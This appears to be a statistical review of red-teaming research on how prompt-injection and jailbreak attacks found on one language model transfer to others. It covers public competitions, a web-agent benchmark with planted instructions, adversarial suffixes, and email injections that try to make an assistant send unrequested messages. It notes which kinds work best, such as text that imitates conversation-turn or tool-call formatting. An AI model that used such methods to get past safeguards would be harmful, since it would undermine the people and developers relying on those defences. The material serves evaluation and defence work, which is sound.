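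The asymmetry can arise even if attacks differ only in strength. The rating formula from the previous section gives each attack a strength and each model a resistance, and it does not distinguish attacks that exploit fundamental weaknesses from those that use simple tricks. Suppose a robust model has a resistance of 3 and a weak one has a resistance of 0. An attack of strength 3 found on the robust model succeeds half the time when rerun there and 95% of the time on the weak model. An attack of strength 0 found on the weak model also succeeds half the time when rerun there, but only 5% of the time on the robust model.

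A gap of 3 is also realistic. In the competition, the success rates of 0.5% on Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to a gap of about 2.9 on this scale. With that gap, the formula predicts that attacks that succeed in 50% of reruns on Opus 4.5 will succeed about 95% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks that had won against Opus 4.5 did not exceed 81% on any model. Some of them may have fit Opus 4.5 better than other models, but this is only a hint, because mixing very reliable attacks with unreliable ones would also lower the average.

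The choice of scenarios is harder to rule out. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 therefore come from a minority of scenarios, presumably those in which agents are easiest to manipulate, while the attacks from weaker models come from both easy and hard scenarios. An attack could then seem to transfer well only because its scenario is easy. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenarios would show how much this matters.

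The first competition comes close to that comparison. Participants beat every model in every scenario, and the sample contains nearly five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, so the attacks from each source model cover almost the same scenarios. Attacks from the more robust models still transferred better. An easy set of scenarios therefore can't fully explain the general pattern, although it could account for some of the very large gap in the second competition.

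### Attacks that participants carried from model to model

In both benchmarks, an attack's source model is the model on which the organisers recorded the success they sampled, which isn't necessarily the model on which the attack was developed. Suppose a participant finds an attack on a weak model, tries it on eight others and finally succeeds with it against Opus 4.5. If the organisers sample that last success, they will list Opus 4.5 as the source. The attack will then transfer well, but only because the participant had already selected it for working on several models.

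For several models in the second competition, successes became more frequent after some 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. The organisers suspect that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the increases came when participants discovered templates that worked on many models.

A few people also had a large influence on the results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. The four largest groups each had a single author, a different person in each case, and the fifth had nine. The competition's findings about near-universal attacks therefore depend heavily on who took part and which models they tried.

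The largest group contained 63 successful attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian describes it as a universal attack. But nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 pairings, and 63 successes can cover at most a third of them. Because the group includes only successes, we also cannot tell from its size how often the template failed. The template clearly worked in many places, but this does not show that it works on every one of the nine models in every one of the 21 scenarios.

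If participants carried attacks between models, the asymmetry is still useful to a defender, because an attack that has beaten Opus 4.5 remains a serious threat to other models. But the asymmetry would have a different explanation, and a red team that works only on Opus 4.5 might find attacks that fit it closely and transfer less well than these 44 did. To test this, the organisers would have to give separate groups of participants access to one model each, then try each group's attacks on the other models.

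Rerunning each attack only once is a smaller problem. It hardly affects the averages, because random failures and successes largely cancel out over hundreds of attacks, but it matters a good deal for any single attack. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that did not transfer to any closed model, and Dziemian calls them safe to publish for that reason. But an attack that works 10% of the time on each of ten closed models would fail a single attempt on all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the 95 may occasionally work on those models.

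### A benchmark with no participants to carry attacks

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar asymmetry with a fixed set of attacks. They placed hidden instructions in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and gave agents ordinary tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link, so no language model had to judge the results. The benchmark combines 18 tasks with 35 attack texts to make 630 attacks, and all six models faced every one. The researchers did not adjust any attack to suit a model or transfer attacks from one model to another.

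The figures below come from the benchmark's results. The counts for three of the models are calculated from the percentages that Korgul and colleagues report, and the last column shows the average transfer rate to the other five models.

| Source model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 630 | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 (13%) | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 (17%) | 70.4% |
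| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 128 (20%) | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 (27%) | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 (30%) | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 (43%) | 39.1% |

The fewer attacks succeeded against a model, the better those attacks transferred to other models, without exception. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that beat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones, and that an attacker could develop attacks against the strongest agent and expect them to transfer.

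Every model faced the same attacks, and the asymmetry in transfer rates comes from how many succeeded against each model. Eighty attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 128 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 72 against both. The transfer rate is therefore 90% from GPT-5 to Claude (72 of 80) and 56% from Claude to GPT-5 (72 of 128). Whenever two models have different totals and at least one successful attack in common, the transfer rate is higher from the model with the smaller total.

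Each transfer rate is more informative when compared with the target's ordinary success rate. Of the attacks that beat GPT-5, 89% also beat DeepSeek-R1, compared with 43% of all attacks. Of those that beat DeepSeek-R1, 26% also beat GPT-5, compared with 13% of all attacks. In both directions, attacks that beat one model were about twice as likely as attacks overall to beat the other. Korgul and colleagues describe attacks from DeepSeek-R1 as transferring poorly, but their success rate on GPT-5 was low because GPT-5 resists most attacks.

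This comparison isn't possible for the Gray Swan competitions because each source model contributed a different set of attacks. But it suggests that a low transfer rate from weak to strong models should not by itself count as evidence that the attacks rely on superficial tricks.

Llama 4 Maverick's results count against the idea that attacks transfer well because they have overcome good safety training. The model completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, the lowest share of the six, so it may have avoided many attacks because it was a poor agent. Yet attacks that beat it transferred slightly better on average than attacks that beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 83% of the tasks. In this benchmark, a low attack success rate on the source model was a good predictor of transfer, whatever the reason the other attacks failed.

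The shared successes may not be due to the wording of the attacks, either. Of the 80 attacks that beat GPT-5, 77 used planted buttons, as did 113 of the 128 that beat Claude. In a further test of the three open models on the copy of LinkedIn, attacks in a person's About section succeeded more than half the time, while the same kind of attack in a random post hardly ever did. When the same attack beats two models, they may share only a tendency to click buttons in prominent places. This is another form of the scenario problem from the second Gray Swan competition.

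Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, but success rates differed by less than 3% across three runs on a sample of 120 tasks, so chance probably had little effect on the averages. Their attacks are far less varied than those of hundreds of human participants. The benchmark shows that the asymmetry can appear without anyone taking attacks from one model to another, but it can't show how much this practice contributed to the asymmetry in the competitions.

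Developing attacks on the strongest model takes more effort. In the second Gray Swan competition, a successful attack took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 transferred much better, but an attacker who only wanted to beat weak models could have found plenty of working attacks with far less effort.

### Newer models

All the models in these studies are older than today's leading ones, and the only direct evidence on how attacks transfer between models comes from that older generation. Gray Swan said in March 2026 that it would update its second benchmark every quarter through further competitions. But on its *Latest News* page, the last post before 17 August 2026 is the March summary of the original results, and the page has no report on a later round.

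A newer benchmark tries collected attacks on more recent models. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported in August that Anthropic had developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen for working broadly, and it replaces the benchmark from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had come close to the best possible result. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so even attacks chosen for their breadth usually failed on both.

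Part of the improvement may come from the earlier competition. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open models so that they could train defences, and held back the rest of the data to keep the benchmark useful. A newer model may therefore have learned to resist attacks like those in the test but remain vulnerable to new kinds. The published success rates also don't show how well attacks found on Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol work against the other model or against weaker ones, a comparison that would extend the older findings.

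## How much of a winning prompt's score is chance?

Gray Swan reran the winning attacks from its second competition, word for word, on the models they had beaten. On several models, up to half of the attacks failed. Models generate text partly at random, so one early word can decide whether a reply becomes a refusal or a set of instructions. A setting called temperature controls how much the wording varies.

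*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes tests that sent the same requests repeatedly at the standard temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally. About half of the requests eventually succeeded through repetition alone, according to a judge that assessed the content of the replies. The paper leaves open whether repetition brings out harmful replies that the model usually suppresses or just produces some incoherent text that the judge wrongly counts as a success.

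A team that keeps only high scorers drops the unlucky attacks whose low scores would have balanced the lucky ones. The size of the resulting winner's curse is the expected gap between the selected attack's measured and true success rates:

bias = E[measured rate of the selected attack − true rate of the selected attack]

The expectation E averages over many repetitions of the whole tournament, including the selection. For an attack chosen in advance, the bias is zero because good and bad luck cancel out across those repetitions.

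Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in commercial experiments, where a company tests several options and adopts the best performer. They distinguish this bias from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option truly is than the best one available. If twenty attacks all have a true success rate of 60%, a team that picks the top scorer has no regret, but the score will almost certainly be too high. That error matters if the team publishes the score, but not if it only needs a working attack.

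### A thousand prompts

Suppose a red team has 1,000 prompts for one target model. Unknown to the team, 900 are weak, with a true success rate of 2%, and 100 are strong, with a true rate of 30%.

The team tries each prompt once and keeps every success. It can expect to keep about 18 of the 900 weak prompts, which each succeed 2% of the time, and 30 of the 100 strong ones, which each succeed 30% of the time. These 48 prompts have a measured success rate of 100% because the team dropped every prompt that failed. If the team runs them all again, it should see about 0.4 successes from the weak prompts and 9 from the strong ones, for a success rate of about 20%.

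Now suppose the team tries each prompt five times and keeps those with at least three successes. The chance that a strong prompt qualifies is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

A weak prompt's chance is less than 1 in 10,000. The team keeps about 16 prompts, nearly all of them strong.

| | One try, keep every success | Five tries, keep three or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts used | 1,000 | 5,000 |
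| Weak prompts kept | 18 | 0.07 |
| Strong prompts kept | 30 | 16.3 |
| Measured success rate | 100% | 64% |
| True success rate | 20% | 30% |
| Bias | 80 points | 34 points |

The extra tries removed the weak prompts, but the winning prompts' score is still more than twice their true rate. A strong prompt succeeds an average of 1.5 times in five tries, so one that reaches three was lucky. The strict threshold also discarded about 84 of the 100 strong prompts.

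With 50 tries each and a threshold of ten successes, the team would keep about 96 of the strong prompts and almost none of the weak ones. The kept prompts' measured success rate would be about 30.6%, close to their true rate, because the threshold falls in the wide gap between the two groups and few prompts need luck to pass it.

That accuracy disappears if the team reports only its single best prompt. The strong prompts are all equally good, so the top one is just the luckiest. Its score would average about 83% with five tries per prompt, 47% with 50, and still about 35% with 500, which would take half a million attempts in total. More tries reduce the bias, but it also depends on how many similar candidates compete and how few the team keeps.

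### Repeating every attack

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks. They ran each one 50 times against a simulated application, also built on GPT-4o, with a fresh conversation each time. GPT-4o also judged the results. From these 19,200 runs, they calculated a success rate for each attack.

Most of the success rates were close to zero and the rest were spread out above that, much as in the invented example. Trying each attack once would have estimated the same average but would not have shown the spread. A program whose attacks each succeed 5% of the time has the same average as one that writes five attacks that always work for every 95 that never do. Freenor and colleagues argue that the second program matters more to an attacker who can try an attack repeatedly.

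They then used the rates to improve the attack-writing program. The method finds pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates and shows them to a language model, which writes an addition to the program's instructions meant to produce more attacks like the successful one in each pair. The team generated ten such additions and kept the one whose attacks had the highest average success rate.

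They also repeated the procedure with pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. Both versions improved the attack writer, but the one based on repeated trials improved it more. The invented example suggests why. If a team tries each prompt once and pairs a random success with a random failure, the stronger prompt is the one that succeeded in only about 58% of pairs. In another 39%, the two prompts are equally good, so any lesson drawn from the difference in wording is spurious. In the remaining 3%, the weaker prompt succeeded.

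Freenor and colleagues plot the improvement as a shift in distributions but don't quantify it, so it is hard to say whether it justifies 50 times as many runs. The best of ten additions was also chosen by its score. This should have inflated the scores of both versions by similar amounts, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The experiment used only one target, so it can't show whether the attacks were better written or fit GPT-4o more closely.

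Fifty repeats also leave some uncertainty about individual attacks. The team found that further repeats hardly changed the estimates, but an attack with a true success rate of 30% can easily score anywhere from 17% to 43% in 50 tries. Fifty tries are enough to distinguish it from an attack that almost never works, but not to rank it against attacks with true rates of 25% or 35%.

### The same error in benchmark scores

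Developers also search for prompts that raise a model's score on ordinary tests, trying many sets of instructions on the same questions and reporting the highest score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting bias. The paper is about benchmark tuning and includes no attacks, but the selection step is the same as in a red-teaming tournament.

One of their simulations isolates the effect of luck by making every candidate prompt equally good, with a true score of about 60%. Each prompt was tested on 500 questions. System A used the highest-scoring prompt from a growing number of candidates, while system B always had three to choose from.

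| Candidates for system A | Excess in A's best score | How often A beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The two systems were equally good throughout, and A pulled ahead only because it had searched more. In theory, the excess in the winning score due to chance is roughly proportional to σ√(2 ln H)/√M, where H is the number of candidates, M is the number of questions, and σ is how much the score varies from one question to the next. The excess grows slowly as candidates are added, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

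Zhang and colleagues also searched for prompts on real maths and law questions with eleven open models. They used two search methods and four search budgets, which made 176 combinations. Each search left a shortlist of six or ten prompts, which they scored on more than 1,000 questions that the search had not used. They compared several ways of turning the results into a reported score:

- Report the highest score on all the questions. A standard confidence interval around it doesn't help, because its centre is still the inflated score.
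- Choose the winner on some of the questions and report its score on the rest.
- Repeat that split several times with different questions on each side, and average the results.
- Use PromptEval, an existing method that scores only some pairings of prompt and question and fills in the others with a statistical model.
- Use SIREN, the team's own correction.

SIREN starts once the search is over and the shortlist is fixed. It works as follows:

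1. Divide the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and give each a weight that rises with its score.
3. Score the prompts on the other half, and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new random halves, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts, thousands of times over, without repeating the search.

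The second half of the questions doesn't affect the weights, so luck in the first half can't inflate the score. SIREN uses weights rather than a single winner because the winner can change abruptly when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

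In the four combinations of subject and search method, the highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, so much of the gap may not be due to chance. In these experiments, the rule gave a prompt that scored 30% only about 5% more weight than one that scored 25%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, which the best prompt should beat even without luck.

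Zhang and colleagues address this by also comparing each method with its own target. The highest score was then only 0.22 points too high on average, about the same as SIREN's typical error of 0.24 points. But they treated the recorded answers as the whole truth, so this check could miss luck in the answers themselves. The simulation is better evidence for the size of the winner's curse because its true scores are known.

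The guarantees for SIREN require a fixed shortlist, separate evaluation questions that are representative of future ones, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. A red team could meet these conditions by ending its search and then scoring the surviving attacks on a fresh set of harmful requests. If it then used the results to improve the attacks, the guarantees would no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

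Unequal effort also biases comparisons in red teaming. If one attack method generates 50 candidates and another generates three, comparing their best scores favours the first even if the two methods are equally good. The bias can be larger than in benchmarks, because a benchmark score averages hundreds of answers, while many red teams judge an attack on one or two attempts, where the error can be tens of points. SIREN's weighted average is an odd summary for a red team that wants to know about its most dangerous attack, because it gives the expected score of an attack picked at random from the shortlist, with better odds for higher scorers.

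### Fresh reruns

The simplest remedy is to run the selected attacks again and report only the new results. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the team could run each of its 48 one-try winners another 20 times. About 187 of those 960 attempts would succeed, giving an unbiased estimate of about 20% for the batch's average success rate.

Reruns can also improve the selection. Suppose the team keeps only the winners that succeed at least three times in those 20 attempts. It would keep about 29 of the 30 strong prompts and probably drop all the weak ones. This would take 1,960 attempts in total, compared with 5,000 for the plan that gave every prompt five tries and kept only 16. The total is lower because only prompts that had already succeeded once get extra attempts.

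But if the team uses the reruns to choose a prompt, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of its success rate. The best of the 30 strong prompts would score about 52% in its 20 reruns purely by luck, so the team would need another round of attempts to measure its rate. Reruns also require access to the same version of the target. If the developer updates the model first, the team can't tell whether an attack failed by chance or because the update fixed the weakness.

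### Splitting the results

A team that can't run more tries can split the ones it has. In the example, it might use the first three of each prompt's five tries for selection and the other two for estimation. If it keeps prompts with at least two successes in the first three tries, about 23 remain. These prompts succeed in about 71% of the tries used for selection and about 29% of those used for estimation. The 29% is an unbiased estimate of their true success rate.

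Selecting on three tries is less reliable than selecting on five, and one of the 23 prompts will typically be weak. The estimate also rests on only about 45 attempts, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data by using each of the two parts once for selection and once for estimation, then averaging the results.

Berman and colleagues compared corrections of this kind in simulated experiments, and none was best in every case. Cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar. When one option was clearly better than the others, the uncorrected score worked best, because the winner hadn't needed luck to come first and a correction mostly adds noise. A red team therefore has little to gain from splitting its results if its top attack succeeds in 45 of 50 tries and the next best in five of 50, but much more to gain if it has twenty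 attacks with success rates near 60%.

### Shrinkage towards the group mean

Shrinkage adjusts each score towards the average of all the attacks:

adjusted rate = group mean + w × (measured rate − group mean)

The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between attacks rather than chance. It rises with the number of tries.

The average true rate of the 1,000 prompts is 4.8%. With one try each, w is about 0.154, and a prompt that succeeded gets an adjusted rate of 4.8% + 0.154 × 95.2%, or about 20%. This matches the rerun rate without requiring new attempts. With five tries, w is about 0.48, and the adjustment lowers the average for the 16 winners from 64% to 33%, close to the true 30%.

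Shrinkage also makes it fairer to compare attacks that were tried different numbers of times, as happens when a search drops unpromising attacks early. On these figures, an attack with two successes in two tries has an adjusted rate of 30%, while one with 20 successes in 50 has an adjusted rate of 37%. Their raw scores, 100% and 40%, rank them in the opposite order.

Shrinkage takes few attempts, but it depends on knowing how much the true rates vary, which one try per prompt can't reveal. The team would also expect 48 successes if all 1,000 prompts had a true rate of 4.8%, and then the winners would succeed in only 4.8% of reruns. The team has to repeat at least some attacks before it can choose a sensible weight.

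The formula can also misjudge individual attacks. A prompt that succeeds in all five tries gets an adjusted rate of 50%, although no prompt in the example has a true rate above 30%. This happens because the prompts form two separate groups, and the formula uses a single average and a single weight for both. Freenor and colleagues suggest describing their own success rates with a mixture of several curves, one for each cluster, and doing the same here would give better adjustments. In other cases, shrinkage underrates a rare attack that is far better than the rest.

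### Errors that repeat

All three remedies assume that the errors are random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that use a predictive model to estimate how well a new policy would have worked, and proves that splitting the data does not remove the bias if the model's errors are systematic. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, designed so that no policy could do better than random assignment, such evaluations gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. A judge that consistently scores a certain kind of harmless reply as a success would cause the same problem in red teaming, because it would repeat the error in every rerun.

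## Why does selection against one model favour prompts that fail on others?

Rerunning an attack can show that it works on its source model, but not why. The attack may exploit a weakness that most models share or one specific to the source model, and its score is the same either way.

### Three parts of a score

The consequences are easier to follow if we split an attack's measured score into three parts:

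measured score = general strength + target-specific fit + noise

General strength is how well the attack works across models, relative to the average attack. Target-specific fit is how much better or worse it does on this model than its general strength would predict, and noise is luck. The sum omits the model's overall resistance, which the Bradley–Terry formula includes, because resistance lowers every attack's score equally and doesn't change the attacks' ranking.

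Suppose a team has a large pool of attacks in which the three parts of the score are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for general strength, 1 for target-specific fit and 2 for noise. Measured scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The top 1% of a bell curve averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so if the team keeps the top 1% of attacks, their measured scores average about 5.3 units above the pool's mean.

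A very high score usually requires all three parts to be high, and on average each part contributes in proportion to its variance. Half of the winners' lead is therefore luck, a quarter is general strength and a quarter is target-specific fit.

| Average for the winners | General strength | Target-specific fit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When selected | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Rerun on the source model | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.67 |
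| Run on an unrelated model | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

When the winning prompts are rerun on the target model, their luck is new and averages zero. On an unrelated model, their fit to that model also averages zero, because they weren't selected for it.

To convert these units into success rates, suppose they are log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average attack succeeds 5% of the time on both models. An attack 5.33 units above average would succeed 92% of the time, one 2.67 units above 43%, and one 1.33 units above 17%. Luck accounts for 49 of the 75 percentage points between the first and last figures, but a team that saw only those two might attribute the whole drop to overfitting.

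The winners still beat the average attack on the new model, so selection doesn't favour prompts because they fail elsewhere. But target-specific fit raises a prompt's score as much as an equal amount of general strength does, which is how prompt 1 in the opening example could outrank prompt 2 on model A.

More attempts on the source model help only by reducing noise. With unlimited attempts there would be no noise, and the top 1% would average 3.8 units above the pool on the source model and 1.9 on an unrelated one. Both figures are higher than before (2.67 and 1.33), but the gap between them is wider, because half of the winners' real advantage still comes from fitting the source model.

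A team can estimate the size of each part by running its whole pool twice on model A and once on model B. In this example, the correlation between the two runs on A would be 0.5, because general strength and target-specific fit together make up half the variance. The correlation between A and B would be 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives 0.5, the share of the real differences on A that also appear on B. The team has to include the losing attacks because the winners' scores are too close together to give a useful correlation.

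Real models are seldom completely unrelated. If a sibling of the source model shared half of the target-specific variance, the winners would average about 2 units above the pool on the sibling, which is between their results on the rerun and on the unrelated model. There may also be more than one kind of general strength. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that three underlying traits explain 77% of the variance between models' abilities on safety tests: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. An attack that exploits loose refusals could therefore work on many models and still fail on strict ones. But the 77% comes from safety tests, not tournament winners, so it can't be used as the share of a winning attack's score that comes from general strength.

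### What an attack can fit

The most extreme example comes from images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a program altered harmless pictures so that guard models, which screen content for safety, would flag them as unsafe. The pictures fooled the guard model they were tuned on 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but other guard models only 0.7% to 3.7%. The paper attributes this gap to each guard model having a different component for processing images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise attributes the weak transfer of image attacks to features specific to the model the attack was tuned on.

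A text attack can depend on the target model's input format. Models use different markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's message and tool output, so an attack that relies on one model's markers may have no effect on another.

Selected prompts can also fit the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a case in which the attack success rate was 14% without a role prompt, which tells the model to act as a particular character. Adding a role prompt changed the rate by −10 to +50 percentage points, depending on the role. The same personality trait could make one combination of model and attack more dangerous and another less so, so a developer can't pick one role that is safe everywhere. A tournament that uses only one system prompt can't distinguish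 fit to that system prompt from fit to the model.

Sampling temperature can also affect which prompts are selected. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average one-shot rate hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest settings, but the spread of rates across prompts changed a lot. Two teams could therefore report the same average at different temperatures and still keep different prompts.

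The choice of behaviours can also mislead a team, because a search that uses requests the model often grants anyway will overstate how well its attacks work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of requests about violent crimes and 20.31% of requests for sexual content when no attack was used. Under attack, the rates for all eleven categories of harm were between about 15% and 23%. The attacks raised the rate by up to 15 percentage points in some categories, but in at least one the rate was lower under attack than without it.

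The same benchmark shows how a judge can influence the ranking. Attacks that disguise text with encodings or unusual characters had some of the lowest success rates. The models may have failed to decode the requests, or the judge may have been unable to read the disguised replies. In the second case, a different judge might score the same attack on the same model as a success.

How well a prompt fits the behaviours used in the search is separate from how well it fits the target model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) on each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on the request used in the search but worked on others. The similarity between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.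 The particular suffix and request mattered much more, so some suffixes were stronger than others across many requests on the same model.

### Attacks that did not carry over

Zou et al. (2023) introduced GCG, a search method for adversarial strings, and reported that strings found on a few open models also worked on others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this more widely, on 13 open models. They repeated the search on three of the original sets of source models, made three strings from each, and measured how much the strings raised the share of harmful replies over the same requests without them.

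The results were inconsistent. Strings found on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco 7B, and strings from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B-beta, the average increase was zero. When Meade and colleagues searched on Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, the strings found on each model failed on the other.

The resistant models had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Other models had learned to refuse by imitating example replies, and some of these looked just as safe when not under attack. One, which Meade and colleagues trained on replies from Llama 2 7B, gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for Starling. Yet GCG found strings that worked on it within the first few steps of the search.

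Some of these failures have causes other than target-specific fit. GCG often failed on the preference-trained models even when it searched on them directly. On Llama 2 13B, its strings raised the rate by only 4 points on average, so there was little success to transfer. The Vicuna strings are better evidence of target-specific fit, because GCG worked well on Vicuna 7B and the strings still failed on most of the resistant models. Some of that drop, though, reflects the new targets' greater overall resistance.

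Meade and colleagues also tested whether the strings worked only on the 25 requests used in the search. On four models trained by imitation, the strings worked even better on 25 new requests from the same collection, and also worked on four other test sets. A team that checked its winners only on new requests would have found no overfitting, even though many of the strings failed on other models.

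The study used one attack method, limited each search to 24 hours and judged only whether replies were harmful, not whether they were useful to an attacker. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that later work improved the transfer of such suffixes by removing constraints from the search objective, which suggests that some of the failure to transfer came from the search setup rather than the models.

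A more recent comparison uses attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, in which people wrote emails meant to trick an AI assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared cases where the same team sent identical text to two models behind the same defence. When a text succeeded on one model, it also succeeded on the other in 44 of 307 cases, or 14.3%.

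Russinovich also gives a lower figure of 7.7%. In 285 pairs of submissions, the text beat at least one model, and in 22 of those it beat both. The 14.3% transfer rate is the chance that a success on one model recurs on the other, so it counts each of the 22 pairs twice, once from each model, and the other 263 once. That makes 44 successes out of 307.

Participants chose which texts to resubmit, so neither figure describes winning attacks in general. The transfer rate also varied with the defence. It was 4.5% (4 of 88) with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, and 38.9% (14 of 36) with a second model acting as a judge. The calculation also doesn't include how often the attacks succeed when rerun on the first model, so luck may explain some of the failures.

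Another of Russinovich's results doesn't depend on what participants resubmitted. To test a new defence against such attacks, Russinovich ran all 2,018 texts that had fully succeeded in the contest on gpt-oss-20b, an open model that hadn't been a target, with and without the defence. Without it, 128 of 2,052 attempts (6%) succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, and 117 of 1,537 (8%) succeeded on a second new model, Qwen3-30B. There were more attempts than texts on gpt-oss-20b because some texts had beaten more than one level.

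Of the 1,537 attempts that Russinovich made on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, 62 worked on both, compared with about 8 expected if the results were independent. About 59% of the attempts that worked on gpt-oss-20b also worked on Qwen3-30B. A bell curve would describe this pool poorly, because a few of the contest's winning attacks were broadly effective while most failed on both models.

Attacks that imitated the formatting of conversation turns or tool calls made up at least 90% of the successes on each model. Attacks designed to evade detectors made up most of the collection but worked only about 0.4% of the time. Participants had to get past detectors to win, so the contest selected for evasion, which didn't help against new models without detectors.

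The contest's system prompt also affected transfer. It included warnings not to follow instructions found in emails, and removing these warnings raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 7% to 25% in a sample of 256 attempts. The winning texts had already succeeded on their source models despite the warnings, which evidently protected gpt-oss-20b better. A good part of the failure to transfer therefore came from differences in how the models responded to their system prompts.

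### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when jailbreaks are likely to transfer between models. They made a fixed set of 10,329 attacks by pairing each of 33 strategies with each of 313 harmful requests, and ran it on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every attack ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

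An attack's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. The attack counted as a success on the target if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher, so the test measures success within ten tries rather than on a single try. An attack that works one time in ten on the target would pass about 65% of the time.

Angell and colleagues compared two models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording each model's internal representation of every prompt, which is the list of numbers the model computes partway through processing it. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in that model. Similarity is the number of these neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in either. Two models are therefore similar if they group the same prompts together, even if the underlying numbers are quite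 different.

They then used AUROC to measure how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Strength predicted success better when the models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The strong transfer between dissimilar models points to general strength, and the better prediction between similar models suggests that similar models share some target-specific fit.

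AUROC measures ranking rather than transfer rate, so it can be high even if only 1% of attacks succeed on a target, as long as those few were among the strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues also averaged the results for both directions of transfer, which hides the asymmetry between strong and weak models seen in the public competitions. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry with suffixes, which transferred better from a more resistant Llama model to a less resistant Qwen model than the other way round.

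The evidence is also thinner than the reported 380 pairs of models suggest, because both measures are the same in either direction, leaving only 190 separate comparisons. The trend was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer at which to measure similarity because it predicted transfer best. Through the same winner's curse, that choice may have made the link look stronger than it would in a new set of models.

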